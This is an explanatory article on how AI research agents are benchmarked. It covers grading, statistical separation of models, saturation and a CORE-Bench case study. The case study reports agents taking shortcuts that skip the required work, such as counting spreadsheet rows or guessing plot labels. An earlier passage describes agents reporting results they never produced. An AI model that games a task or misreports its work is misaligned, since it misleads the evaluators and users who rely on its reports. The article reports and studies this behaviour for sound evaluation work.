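# AI agents in scientific research: how they fail, how reliable they are, and whether benchmarks still separate the best models

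## Benchmarks made from real scientific work

Researchers and AI companies use language models for parts of scientific work, such as writing analysis code, processing raw laboratory data and drafting papers. They test how well a model does this work, and whether a newer model does it better, with a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed way of scoring the results. Many recent benchmarks take their tasks from real research, often from published papers.

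A language model on its own only produces text. An agent is a language model that works through many steps, using tools such as a terminal, files and a web browser. The scaffold is the software that gives the model those tools, manages its memory and determines when it stops. An agent's score therefore reflects both the model and the scaffold. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for engineers from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, defines evaluating an agent as testing the two together. A frontier model is one of the most capable models available at a given date. For example, OpenAI's GPT-5 was a frontier model in 2025 but is not one at the end of 2026.

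A run is one complete attempt by an agent at one task. Because a model's output varies between runs, the same agent can pass a task once and then fail it, so careful testers run each task several times. The grader is the program, model or person that decides whether the output is right. In most benchmarks, the grader compares the output with a reference answer that the benchmark's makers accepted as correct beforehand and often took from a published paper. Anthropic also distinguishes what an agent reports from the state it leaves behind. An agent can say it has booked a flight when the airline's database holds no reservation. Similarly, it can describe an analysis whose output file does not exist.

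### From exam questions to research tasks

The first widely used tests of scientific ability in language models were exams. The best known is GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics. Exams are easy to grade and leave little room for dispute about the right answer. But models soon scored near the top, and high scores turned out to be a poor measure of research ability. *Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Science* (Ferreira da Silva, Abolhasani and colleagues, 2026), a roadmap published by Oak Ridge National Laboratory, reports that agents close to expert level on closed questions still complete only a small fraction of open-ended research tasks. It therefore advises against measuring progress with exam-style tests.

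The Scientific Discovery Evaluation was an early attempt to measure this gap. In *Evaluating Large Language Models in Scientific Discovery*, Song, Lu and colleagues (2025) broke research projects that interested working scientists into 43 scenarios, such as predicting the product of a chemical reaction or finding the gene behind a statistical association, and collected 1,125 questions, each tied to one scenario. GPT-5 scored 0.86 on GPQA-Diamond. On the research scenarios, at its highest reasoning effort, it scored 0.75 in materials science, 0.69 in biology, and 0.60 in both chemistry and physics. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows LLMs still can't do real scientific research* gives GPT-5's average over all scenarios as 0.658, ahead of ten other models.

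Scores vary widely between tasks in the same subject. In chemistry, GPT-5 scored 0.85 on retrosynthesis (planning how to make a molecule by working backwards from it) but 0.23 on working out a molecule's structure from its nuclear magnetic resonance spectrum. An average chemistry score is not much help to a chemist who needs only the second skill.

Some of the drop from 0.86 probably has little to do with research. Guessing gets about a quarter of GPQA-Diamond questions right, whereas many of the scenario questions require a short written answer. Song and colleagues also included scenarios that they consider effectively impossible for human experts to solve without software. The scenario questions still have known answers, and the team took some of the questions from existing sets, including GPQA.

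The second half of the study makes a better case for moving beyond exam questions. In eight projects, a model proposed candidates, a simulator or other program scored them, and the model used the scores to propose better ones. No model did well on questions about transition metal complexes, which are molecules built around a metal atom, yet three models found the best of 1.37 million complexes within 100 proposals. The opposite happened in retrosynthesis, where models that scored well on the questions struggled to produce valid routes of several steps, and the older GPT-4o did better than GPT-5. A model's score on questions about a kind of work only loosely predicts whether it can do that work. Giving the model the work tests this directly, but somebody then has to decide whether the result is right.

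### How a piece of research becomes a task

In a hypothetical example, a paper compares gene activity in two groups of mice using RNA sequencing, which counts the RNA fragments from each gene in each mouse. The researchers test every gene for a difference between the groups and report that 412 genes differ. A benchmark maker turns this into a task by providing the table of counts without the paper's results and asking how many genes differ in activity between the two groups. The reference answer is 412.

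An agent loads the table, discards genes with almost no counts, and runs a respected statistical package, though not the one used in the original study. It reports 371, and the grader marks the run as a failure because the expected answer is 412.

A specialist reading the agent's code would find no mistake in it. Gene counts don't meet the assumptions of simple statistical tests, because active genes have much larger counts than less active ones and also vary more from animal to animal. Analysts therefore use specialised methods, each with its own assumptions about that variation. *From bench to bytes*, a practical guide to such analyses, gives the example of DESeq2, a common package that assumes most genes do not differ strongly and uses data from all the other genes to stabilise its estimate for each one. A package with other assumptions can identify a different set of genes as differing.

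On real data the disagreement can be far larger than 41 genes. *A comparison of methods for differential expression analysis of RNA-seq data* compares ten methods on one set of measurements from 21 mice of two strains, with the same 5% limit on the expected share of false findings. The methods found between 195 and 3,259 differing genes. DESeq, the predecessor of DESeq2, found 598, and the equally popular edgeR found 1,160. All of DESeq's 598 genes were also on edgeR's list, so the two results do not contradict each other, and DESeq is just stricter. *Topology Consistency of Disease-specific Differential Co-regulatory Networks* reports the same pattern for liver cancer, where DESeq found 3,872 genes and edgeR found 11,399 in the same samples.

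Nobody can tell from the mouse data which count is correct, because the genes that truly differ are unknown. As a partial check, the statisticians split mice of a single strain into two arbitrary groups, so that no gene should truly differ, and repeated this five times. Most methods still reported differing genes in at least one split. After further tests on simulated data, the statisticians concluded that no method was best in all circumstances.

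Scientists have long known about this problem. *Consensus-based guidance for conducting and reporting multi-analyst studies* notes that equally justifiable choices in an analysis can lead to different results, and recommends giving the same data to several analysts to see how much the choices matter. *Reprohackathons* (Cokelaer, Cohen-Boulakia and Lemoine, 2023) describes a master's course in which 123 students reanalysed published gene-activity data from an eye cancer. The stated aim was not to match the paper's figures exactly. A benchmark that accepts only 412 holds the agent to a stricter standard than that course, and partly rewards luck in guessing which software the authors used.

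Anthropic offers a useful test of whether a task is fair. Two experts in the field, working independently, should reach the same verdict on an answer, and the task description should make clear everything the grader checks. The mouse task fails both requirements. How to fix it depends on where the task comes from and on who or what grades the answers.

### Where the tasks come from

Benchmark makers draw on four main sources, one of which is the code behind a published paper. In CORE-Bench, for example, the agent receives the authors' code and data, gets the software to run, and answers questions about the output. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) examines this benchmark in detail. For the mouse paper, the authors' script would call their own package, and a successful rerun would print 412. Having the original code removes most of the ambiguity about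 method, so the difficulty comes mainly from missing instructions and old software that no longer installs.

A benchmark made from real papers needs papers whose code works, because otherwise there is no trustworthy reference answer. This skews the selection toward reproducible work. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) criticises CORE-Bench for drawing on projects already known to be reproducible, when in some fields more than half of attempts to reproduce computational results fail. The same paper describes an alternative, REPRO-BENCH, which deliberately includes social science papers that reproduce badly. The agent must rate how well a paper's main findings hold up on a scale from 1 to 4.

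Other benchmarks withhold the code, and the agent redoes the analysis from raw data. *BixBench3* (Koch, Wassie and colleagues, 2026) gives agents the raw files from 20 published biology studies, on average 67 gigabytes per study. Each prompt names the tools, settings, comparisons and filtering rules used in the original study. The team explains that without this guidance an agent could choose a valid alternative and still score low, as in the mouse example. If an agent were told to use the mouse study's package and settings, 371 would be a clear error. The benchmark therefore tests whether agents can carry out a plan, but not whether they can choose one. Any error in a source paper also passes into the benchmark's reference results.

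Experts can also write problems from scratch, which gives them control over the answer, especially when they also create the data. GeneBench-Pro, described by Koch and colleagues, consists of 129 problems in genomics and medicine with simulated datasets. To reach the target number, an agent must make between 3 and 13 statistical decisions, each depending on the one before. The makers estimate that each problem would take an unaided expert 10 to 40 hours. In *LifeSciBench*, which presents a benchmark from OpenAI, Liu, Ho and colleagues note that the original GeneBench used synthetic data and extensive checks to ensure that only one path leads to the correct number. This design avoids the mouse problem, but it also leaves out a feature of real research, where several paths are usually open and the data may not favour any of them.

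The remaining source of benchmark tasks is unpublished research. The contents of a published paper may be in a model's training data, or an agent may find them with a web search. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) avoided both problems in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* by giving agents the central questions of unpublished papers and asking those papers' authors to grade the results.

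### How graders decide

The simplest grading method is exact match, in which a program checks whether the agent's answer equals the reference answer. It is fast and produces the same result every time, but it marks the agent's answer of 371 as wrong. Benchmark makers often allow a tolerance. Song and colleagues, for instance, accepted numerical predictions within a set distance of the reference value. A tolerance works well for measurement error and rounding but less well for differences in method, because a range wide enough to accept all ten counts from the real mouse data, 195 to 3,259, would also accept many wrong answers.

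A program can instead compare whole output files. For the mouse agent, the grader would compare its list of genes with the paper's. If all 371 of its genes are among the paper's 412, the agent has recovered 90% of the published list, which the count alone doesn't show. Koch and colleagues grade this way and pass a file that scores at least 0.80 against the published one. They set that threshold after experts reviewed agents' files and judged which ones kept the main biological meaning of the original. Comparing files is less strict than comparing single numbers, but it still treats the paper's choices as the standard. The invented agent would pass an 80% overlap rule. But an agent that ran DESeq on the real mouse data would fail if the paper had used edgeR, because DESeq's 598 genes cover only 52% of edgeR's 1,160.

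When an answer is a recommendation or an argument, there may be no file to compare. Benchmark makers then write a rubric, a list of points that a good answer should contain, and a language model checks the answer against each one. The 750 tasks in LifeSciBench have an average of 25 criteria each. One task supplies gene-activity measurements from a slice of a cervical tumour and asks for the one or two most promising targeted therapies. The rubric gives ten points for recognising that no cluster of immune cells is present, and three for adding that a common type of immunotherapy may therefore work less well. An answer's score is the share of available points it earns, and the pass mark is 70%. Liu and colleagues chose this format because an answer can reach the right broad conclusion but omit an important caveat, or fail overall but contain reasoning that deserves credit.

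A rubric for the mouse task could give credit for a suitable test and a sensible filter, and accept any count that follows from them. But a sound approach that the rubric's author didn't foresee may get no credit. The model that applies the rubric also makes errors. Anthropic warns that model graders can give different verdicts on the same answer and need to be checked regularly against human judgement.

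Expert review is the most flexible of the four. A specialist can read the mouse agent's code, see that its method is defensible, and accept 371 even if no one anticipated that answer. Reviewing a full research project this way takes days, so Kirgis and colleagues could study only two papers. Their reviewers also knew that an AI had written the work, and may have preferred their own approach to the question. Hiding the author's identity, as academic conferences do, brings back the problem of reviewers with little time or the wrong expertise. In 2014 and 2021, the machine-learning conference NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers independently. The committees disagreed on whether to accept about a quarter of the papers, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if reviewed again.

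## What it means for a benchmark to separate two models

A benchmark separates two models when the gap between their scores is larger than luck would usually produce. Suppose one agent passes 11 of 20 research tasks and another passes 9. The first may be better, or it may have been lucky. The second might have scored higher on another 20 tasks of the same kind, or on another run of the same 20.

### The error in a pass rate and in a difference

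The usual calculation treats a benchmark's tasks as a random sample from a large pool of similar tasks. A model's pass rate on the sample estimates its pass rate on the whole pool, and the standard error (SE) measures how far such an estimate typically strays. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the formula for a pass rate p on n pass/fail tasks:

SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

For a model that passes about 50% of 20 tasks, the standard error of the score is √(0.25/20), or about 11 percentage points. The difference between two models has a larger standard error because both scores vary by chance. If their results are independent, it is √(SE_A² + SE_B²), or about 16 points here. The observed difference falls within 1.96 standard errors of the true one about 95% of the time, a margin of about 31 points. A result of 11 passes against 9 is a gap of only 10 points, so it does not separate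 the two models. Even 12 passes against 7, a gap of 25 points, is within the margin.

The margin shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks, so halving it takes four times as many tasks. Bringing it down to 2 points takes 0.5 × (1.96/0.02)², or about 4,800 tasks. Even then, a benchmark would miss a true gap of exactly 2 points about half the time, because the observed gap would fall below the margin. Detecting that gap 80% of the time takes about 9,800 tasks, because Miller's sample-size formula then uses 2.80 in place of 1.96.

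This limit affects large benchmarks too. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) examines two older models that score 0.46 points apart on HellaSwag, a 10,042-question benchmark of everyday reasoning. The gap is just statistically significant at the usual 5% level under one version of the standard test, and just misses significance under another. HellaSwag would need about twice as many questions to meet the 80% standard for a gap this size.

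These formulas also assume that the tasks are independent, and research tasks often aren't. Several questions about one paper share its data and software, so an agent that cannot install the software fails them all. Miller measured the effect on DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, and found that the correct standard error was three times the one calculated by assuming independence. If a model tended to get all the questions right or all of them wrong within each of the 43 scenarios in the Scientific Discovery Evaluation, the 1,125 questions would give a precision closer to that of 43 independent questions.

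### Comparing models task by task

The 31-point margin rests on the assumption that the two models' results have nothing to do with each other. In practice both models attempt the same tasks and tend to find the same ones hard. A paired comparison uses this. It ignores tasks that both models pass or both fail, and counts the b tasks that only the first model passes and the c tasks that only the second passes. The gap is (b − c)/n, and its standard error is:

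SE = √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

Suppose one model passes 510 of 1,000 tasks and another passes 490. If their results were unrelated, they would disagree on about 500 tasks, meaning one would pass and the other fail. The margin of error on the difference would then be 4.4 points, more than twice the 2-point gap. If they disagree on only 80 tasks, with the first model passing 50 of them and the second passing 30, the margin of error falls to 1.7 points and the benchmark separates them. At that rate of disagreement, reducing the margin of error to 2 points takes about 760 tasks, compared with about 4,800 if the results were unrelated.

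The formula becomes unreliable when there are few disagreements, so statisticians use an exact version of McNemar's test, which assumes that if the models are equally good, each disagreement is equally likely to favour either one. Under that assumption, five disagreements would all favour the same model 6% of the time, and six would do so 3% of the time. So with one run per task, a benchmark of any size cannot separate two models at the 5% threshold unless one passes at least six tasks that the other fails.

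Real models fall between the two extremes. Across 40 pairs of models on a public leaderboard, Kotawala found that the unpaired test needed a median of 2.15 times as many tasks as the paired one (range 1.33 to 5.39). Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared far more pairs and found a similar rule of thumb, that the paired error of the difference between two models' scores is about as large as the error of one model's score. The table applies both calculations to models that score near 50%, using the sizes of two benchmarks from the previous section.

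| Number of tasks | 95% margin, independent results | 95% margin, paired (Wang's rule) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 31 points | 22 points |
| 129 (GeneBench-Pro) | 12 points | 9 points |
| 750 (LifeSciBench) | 5 points | 4 points |
| 4,800 | 2 points | 1.4 points |

Running each task several times and averaging the scores also helps, up to a point. Wang distinguishes noise from variation in a model's answers to the same task from noise due to the choice of tasks. Averaging reduces only the noise from varying answers. In one of Miller's examples, where task difficulty is evenly spread, four runs per task halve the variance of a score, and no number of runs can reduce it by more than two thirds. The gain can be larger when measuring the difference between two similar models, because pairing their results task by task has already removed much of the noise from the choice of tasks. On HumanEval, a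 set of 164 programming problems, Wang estimates that the smallest detectable gap falls from 11 points to 8 with pairing, and to between 2 and 4 with both pairing and averaging.

Wang criticises Terminal-Bench, a set of fewer than 100 tasks that agents carry out in a computer terminal, for basing its error bars only on repeated runs. These error bars show how much a score would vary on the same tasks, but not how much it would vary on different ones. Once models pass some tasks and fail others, a small set of hard tasks is as noisy as a small set of easy ones, even if nobody passes a hard task by guessing. Wang makes an exception for extreme cases, since solving one important open problem would be impressive by itself.

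### A leaderboard whose leaders have converged

The best public data on how well benchmarks separate agents come from software engineering. SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks, each a real problem reported in an open-source project, and its maintainers publish every submitted agent's result on every task. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 134 submissions from 2023 to 2025. The top two each passed 396 tasks. All of the top ten passed the same 285 tasks and failed the same 51, so only the other 164 could affect their ranking.

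Liu and colleagues then ran McNemar's test on each pair of neighbours in the top thirty and found no significant difference in any of the 29 pairs. Neighbours' scores typically differed by a single task, while the typical pair had different results on 61 tasks. Systems further apart in the ranking were easier to distinguish, and 194 of all 435 possible pairs differed significantly. But 435 tests at the 5% threshold would produce about 22 false positives even if all thirty systems were equally good. After a correction for this, 41 pairs still differed significantly. The researchers conclude that the results support two or three broad tiers, depending on the rule for drawing them, rather than thirty ranks.

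The same test works well when the systems differ more. On a larger SWE-bench set of 2,294 tasks, where scores ran from 0.2% to 52.6%, the test separated 14 of 23 neighbouring pairs.

Deleting the tasks on which the leaders agree spreads out their scores but does not help separate them. Liu and colleagues rescored the top thirty on the 209 tasks that divided the top twenty. The spread of scores grew from 8.8 to 18.7 points, but a paired test still separated no neighbours in the ranking, because it already ignores tasks on which both models agree. Adding more tasks of the same kind would help, but only slowly. Liu and colleagues estimate that the benchmark would need about 26,000 tasks to separate a typical pair of leaders.

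The ranking also depends on the mix of tasks. *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?* (2026) gives each software project in SWE-bench Verified equal weight, whereas the official score gives more weight to projects with more tasks. This reweighting changed 38 of the 45 score gaps between pairs in the top ten by at least one point, and seven by at least five. Leads of a point or two therefore depend partly on which projects supplied the most tasks.

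### Saturation and stagnation

A benchmark can fail to separate the leading models at any score. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) calls a benchmark saturated when the top models are statistically indistinguishable and their scores are close to the highest the benchmark allows. It calls a benchmark stagnated when the top models are indistinguishable but their scores are not close to that maximum. A saturated benchmark leaves little room for higher scores, while better models or a better way of testing could separate the scores again on a stagnated one.

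They measure the loss of separation with an index based on the scores of the best and the fifth-best model:

R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

S = exp(−R²)

Here SE is the unpaired standard error of the difference. If the top five tie, R is 0 and S is 1. As the gap grows relative to SE, S falls toward 0. Akhtar and colleagues call an S of 0.7 or more high saturation and 0.9 or more very high. When they calculate SE, they replace the number of tasks with its square root.

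Replacing the number of tasks with its square root greatly affects the result. If the best model passes all 39 tasks on a benchmark the size of CORE-Bench and the fifth-best passes 38, the gap is 1/39, or 2.6 points. Using the square root of 39, about 6.2, gives a standard error of 6.3 points, an R of 0.41 and an S of 0.85, which is high saturation. Using all 39 tasks gives a standard error of 2.5 points, an R of 1.01 and an S of 0.36, which is moderate saturation.

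With either value, the evidence for a difference is a single task. Even 0.36 overstates the separation, because p(1 − p) is zero for a perfect score and the formula therefore assigns no sampling error to 39 out of 39. A model that fails 7% of such tasks in the long run would pass all 39 about 6% of the time.

Akhtar and colleagues use the square root because the benchmarks they study range from a few dozen test items to several hundred thousand. With the full numbers, the largest benchmarks would have such small standard errors that they would almost never count as saturated. The choice is practical, and nothing about the tasks implies that 10,000 of them carry only as much information as 100. The next table shows some of their published cases recalculated with the full number of tasks.

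| Benchmark | Tasks | Gap, first to fifth | S with √n | S with n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 500 | 1.0 points | 0.92 | 0.14 |
| LiveBench | 1,000 | 1.1 points | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| LiveCodeBench | 1,000 | 3.9 points | 0.77 | below 0.001 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | 11.4 points | 0.22 | below 0.001 |

MATH-500 drops from very high saturation to low, although its 1-point gap is still within the ordinary margin of error. The saturation labels don't match the conventional test, because a gap of 1.96 standard errors corresponds to an S of only 0.02. By the index's own error estimate, even Humanity's Last Exam does not separate its first and fifth models, which are 11.4 points apart on 2,500 questions. By the ordinary formula, that gap is almost nine standard errors.

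The index is therefore better at ranking benchmarks by how compressed they are than at classifying any one of them. In sensitivity checks by Akhtar and colleagues, switching from the square root to the full number left the order of the 60 benchmarks largely intact (rank correlation 0.92), but only 18% of them stayed in the same one of five categories.

A second weakness is that the index cannot distinguish saturation from stagnation. Saturation requires scores near the highest possible, but that limit is usually unknown, so Akhtar and colleagues use the best observed score instead. This puts the best model at the ceiling by definition. LiveBench, for example, has an S of 0.99 even though its leaders score about 79%. Akhtar and colleagues recognise the problem and describe LiveBench as probably stagnated, but its label is still "very high saturation".

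A low plateau may be a real ceiling on how well any model can score. Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, applied the index to benchmarks grouped by type of task. On the highly saturated mathematics benchmarks, the best scores were nearly perfect. Most writing benchmarks had top scores well below the maximum, and all but one were highly saturated. Majumdar's explanation is that the right answer to a writing task depends partly on taste, which the prompt does not contain, so no model could score much higher. That is plausible for writing, but shared weaknesses in current models or noisy grading would produce the same pattern, and scores alone cannot distinguish these causes. In the mouse example, an exact-match grader that accepts only 412 lowers the highest score a competent agent can get, and someone has to read the failed runs to discover this.

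### Human level, solved, and no longer ranking models

News about benchmarks often confuses the claim that a model has reached human level with other claims that need different evidence. Whether a model has reached human level depends on which people took the test, how much time they had and which tools they could use. Akhtar and colleagues leave human scores out of their definition, partly because good ones are rarely available and partly because a benchmark can still separate models that score above humans. If experts average 60% on 1,000 tasks and three models score 70%, 80% and 90%, all three are above human level and the benchmark still ranks them easily.

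A benchmark is solved when a model passes nearly every task that can be passed, so calling it solved requires knowing the highest score that correct answers can earn. If 5% of the tasks have wrong reference answers, a model that scores 95% may have solved the benchmark, while a model that scores 99% has probably matched some of the wrong answers.

A benchmark no longer ranks models when the gaps between their scores are within the margin of error. This can happen even when scores are far below the maximum, as on LiveBench. Conversely, a benchmark that most people would call solved could still separate two models. On 10,000 independent tasks, scores of 99.5% and 98% differ by more than nine standard errors, and the first model fails a quarter as often as the second. Whether a benchmark separates models also depends on which models are compared. SWE-bench Verified cannot rank its top systems,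 but it easily separates them from those of 2023.

### Which benchmarks saturate

Akhtar and colleagues calculated the index for 60 text-only benchmarks, most of them widely used. They found high or very high saturation in 29, including 14 with very high saturation. Using the square root of the number of tasks raises these counts, because using the full number would lower S for every benchmark whose leaders are not exactly tied.

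Age and size were the most consistent predictors of saturation in a joint statistical model. The share of saturated benchmarks rose from 43% among those less than two years old to 55% among those older than five years, but taken alone, this trend was not statistically significant. Larger benchmarks were less saturated, partly because of how saturation is measured. A larger test has a smaller standard error, so the same scores produce a lower S.

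Several features that people expect to protect a benchmark showed no reliable effect:

- **Keeping the test questions private.** Private and public benchmarks had similar levels of saturation. The sample contained only four private ones, however, so it could easily have missed a real benefit.
- **Asking for free-form answers.** The 31 open-ended benchmarks did no better than the 28 with fixed answer choices.
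- **Avoiding templates.** Benchmarks with varied wording saturated about as much as those that fill in a fixed pattern.
- **Covering several languages.** Multilingual benchmarks looked more durable, but they were also 16 months younger on average.

Popularity, measured by citations, also made no difference to saturation once age was taken into account. Benchmarks put together by experts were less saturated than others of similar age, and a few stayed unsaturated for years. But the groups differed in age, and the survey can't establish that expert involvement was the cause. It also covers few agent benchmarks. For research tasks, it gives some reason to doubt that secrecy or open-ended answers are enough on their own to prevent saturation, and weaker evidence about what would be enough.

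### What each task contributes

A pass rate counts every task equally, but some tasks say far more than others about which model is better. Item response theory, a method from human testing, puts numbers on this. In the two-parameter version, which *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) sets out, each model has an ability θ, and each task has a difficulty b and a discrimination a. The chance that the model passes the task is:

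P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

When ability equals difficulty, the chance of passing, P, is 50%. Discrimination, a, is the steepness of the curve, so when it is high, a small increase in ability raises the chance of passing a lot. The information that a task provides about a model's ability is a²P(1 − P). The information in the whole test is the sum over its tasks, and the standard error of the ability estimate is 1 divided by the square root of that sum.

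Suppose a is 1 for every task. A task a model passes half the time contributes 0.25, and one it passes 98% of the time contributes about 0.02. The standard error of ability is 0.32 with 39 tasks of the first kind and 1.14 with 39 of the second. A model one unit weaker would pass 27% of the first set but still 95% of the second, so a large difference in ability barely changes the score on the easy set.

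As P approaches 0 or 1, the information approaches zero. If every model passes a task, the results fit a task that is slightly too easy as well as one that is absurdly easy, so its difficulty and discrimination cannot be estimated. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026), which fits item response models to the answers of up to 192 language models, first removes all questions of this kind. These tasks add the same amount to every score, so they cannot change the order. Tasks that every model passes still show what the models can be trusted with, and tasks that every model fails may be faulty or may leave room for better models.

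A task's discrimination also depends on the models used to estimate it. When Liu and colleagues fitted the two-parameter formula to SWE-bench Verified, the tasks on which the top ten systems all got the same result had a higher average discrimination (2.52) than the tasks on which their results differed (1.82). The first group sharply distinguishes systems of 2023 from those of 2025 but doesn't help rank the top ten. The benchmark gave 2.3 times as much information about a middling system as about one in the top ten.

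An agent's estimated ability, like its score, depends on the scaffold as well as the model. *Model or Scaffold?* (Bulut, 2026) divided ability between the two by extending a simpler item response model, one without separate discriminations. The division is unreliable on SWE-bench Verified because most models there appear in only one scaffold. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, where models and scaffolds overlap more, the model accounted for 88% of the variation in ability, the scaffold for 8% and their combination for 4%. The combination can still matter a lot in single cases. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got its best result, 53%, in a scaffold from the software company EPAM, but GPT-4o scored only 26% in it, compared with 38% to 39% in two others.

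Liu and colleagues emphasize scaffolds more, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed between 168 and 317 of the 500 tasks depending on the scaffold. This is compatible with Bulut's percentages, which describe the whole range from weak to strong systems, where differences between models are huge. The leaders' scores are within a few points of each other, so changing the scaffold can easily affect a score more than changing the model.

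To save money, Bulut also tried an adaptive test, which picks each new task to match the current estimate of the agent's ability. On SWE-bench Verified, ability estimates from 25 tasks chosen this way correlated 0.98 with those from all 500. The correlation is this high partly because the systems' scores range from 0.4% to 79%, and resolving a 2-point difference still takes thousands of tasks. The short test's estimates of pass rates were off by 3.2 points on average, which is accurate enough to tell whether a new agent is strong, middling or weak, but not to rank the top ten.

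The method also needs results from many models. *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* (Jiang, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) points out that AI data often differ from the human test data for which the standard methods were designed. A school exam has thousands of test takers and perhaps fifty questions, while an AI benchmark may have thousands of questions and a few dozen models. Bulut cites the paper's finding that estimates of task difficulty and discrimination are poor with 30 test takers. A research benchmark with results from ten models on 40 tasks has only a third as many test takers. Its makers can still publish each model's result on each task, so that anyone can count the tasks on which two models' results differ.

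## CORE-Bench and what can be measured near the ceiling

The top score on CORE-Bench rose from 21% to 95% in under fifteen months. Siegel, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) built the benchmark from 90 papers in computer science, medicine and social science. They took all the code from CodeOcean, a website that stores research code together with the software it needs. They kept only papers whose code could be run with a fairly simple command, finished in under 45 minutes and gave nearly the same results each time.

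CORE-Bench tests agents with questions about the output of each paper's code, such as the accuracy of a trained model or the label on a graph's axis. In the hardest version, CORE-Bench Hard, the agent gets the code, the data and a README with instructions, and has to install the software itself. It passes a task only if it answers every question correctly. CORE-Bench ran each paper's code three times to set the reference answers, and accepted anything within a 95% prediction interval, the range in which a fourth result should fall. The best agent in the paper passed 21% of the hard tasks.

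*CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, a December 2025 post by the benchmark's makers, explains the last part of the rise. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored 42% in CORE-Agent, the scaffold built for the benchmark. Nicholas Carlini ran the same model in Claude Code, Anthropic's scaffold for programming, and it scored 78%. He also found grading errors, and correcting them raised the score to 95%.

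Changing the scaffold also changed the ranking. The older Opus 4.1 led with 51% in CORE-Agent but scored 42% in Claude Code, behind Opus 4.5 and two smaller Claude models. The public leaderboard, *CORE-Bench Hard*, also lists the cost of running each agent on the whole benchmark. Opus 4.1 cost $412 to run when it scored 51%, and Opus 4.5 cost $87 when it scored 78%.

### Errors and shortcuts in the tasks

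Nadgir and colleagues, who include several of the benchmark's original makers, then studied the agents' logs, which record every command an agent ran and everything it wrote. They used a language model to flag suspicious runs, and read all of those and all the failures themselves. They were looking for failed runs in which the agent had done the task properly and passing runs in which it had skipped the work.

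They found errors in 15 of the 45 tasks and shortcuts in 20. Four tasks had both, so 31 had some problem. In seven of the 15 tasks with errors, the grader rejected good answers, for example because an agent gave an unrounded number where the reference answer was a rounded one taken from a figure. Another four were unsolvable, including one whose data had disappeared from the web. Three had unclear or mistaken questions. The remaining task asked for the highest value on an axis, but its reference answer was the lowest.

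Most of the shortcuts relied on answers already present in the files. One question asked how many counter-arguments a study's defenders had made about methods, and an agent could count the matching rows in a spreadsheet without running the paper's code. Another asked for the label of the blue line in a plot, which an agent could guess because the plotting software assigns colours in a fixed order. Nadgir and colleagues allowed some savings of effort, and an agent that ran only the scripts it needed still passed.

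These problems were hard to see earlier because weak agents rarely got far enough to encounter them. One of the most common failures was conflicting software versions, which kept agents from installing the software they needed and so from reaching the grading errors. The team removed 16 tasks, edited 15 and added 10. The corrected benchmark, CORE-Bench v1.1, has 39 tasks.

### Scores on the corrected version and in new fields

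The corrections did not restore CORE-Bench's ability to separate the best agents. Nadgir and colleagues tested 20 agents, each a different combination of model, scaffold and settings. Opus 4.6 in CORE-Agent passed all 39 tasks, and five agents using OpenAI models passed 38, or 97.4%.

One agent passed every task, which makes McNemar's test easy to apply. Each task that another agent failed counts in the leader's favour, and a statistically significant difference requires at least six such tasks. Six of the other 19 agents failed six or more tasks. The remaining 13 scored from 87% to 97% and are statistically tied with the leader. The benchmark can therefore still identify weak combinations of model and scaffold, but it cannot rank the good ones.

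Good scores might also come from tuning, because developers who watch an agent's results on one benchmark while working on it can fit it to that benchmark. To test for this, Nadgir and colleagues made a second set of 19 tasks, mostly from engineering and physics, with a few from economics and computer science. Twelve agents, all OpenAI models in the company's Codex CLI scaffold, each passed between 16 and 19 of them.

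The result makes it unlikely that high scores depend on the original fields, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. With only 19 tasks, an agent that passes 17 could have a long-run pass rate from 69% to 97%. The team also removed five tasks after logs of failed runs by these same 12 agents revealed errors in the tasks. Removing them was reasonable, but checking only failed runs finds errors that lower scores and misses those that raise them. The new tasks also have the same form as the old ones, so they test whether agents can handle a new field but not how they would do with messier code.

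### What differed between agents with similar scores

Cost varied widely. GPT-5.3-Codex at medium reasoning effort and GPT-5.4 at high effort both passed 38 of 39 tasks, but GPT-5.3-Codex cost about 60% less. The ranking by cost differs from the ranking by tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes) because companies charge different prices per token and some scaffolds save money by reusing text the model has already processed.

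The scaffold mattered even more. The table shows the share of tasks that three models passed in different scaffolds. OpenCode is an open-source scaffold, and the last column uses Claude Code for the Claude models and Codex CLI for GPT-5.4.

| Model | CORE-Agent | OpenCode | Developer's own scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 82.1% | 82.1% | 89.7% |
| Opus 4.6 | 100% | 82.1% | 92.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 51.3% | 84.6% | 94.9% |

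Reasoning settings differ between some cells, but GPT-5.4 had the same setting in CORE-Agent and Codex CLI, and its scores still differed by 44 points. CORE-Agent was the worst scaffold for GPT-5.4 and the best for Opus 4.6, so no single ranking of scaffolds fits both models.

Judging from the logs, most of GPT-5.4's failures in CORE-Agent happened because the scaffold cut its work short. Its runs there averaged about 36 messages whether they passed or failed, but it needed about 75 when it passed the same tasks in Codex CLI. In one task, CORE-Agent's output handling ended the run before the main analysis had started. Of the 19 tasks that GPT-5.4 failed in CORE-Agent, it passed 18 in at least one version of Codex CLI.

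Time limits may explain some of the other differences. CORE-Agent had five hours per task, while the other scaffolds had 45 minutes. Five of Claude Code's seven failures were timeouts, and in one of them Opus 4.6 had already computed the right answer. With more time, Claude Code might have matched CORE-Agent's perfect score.

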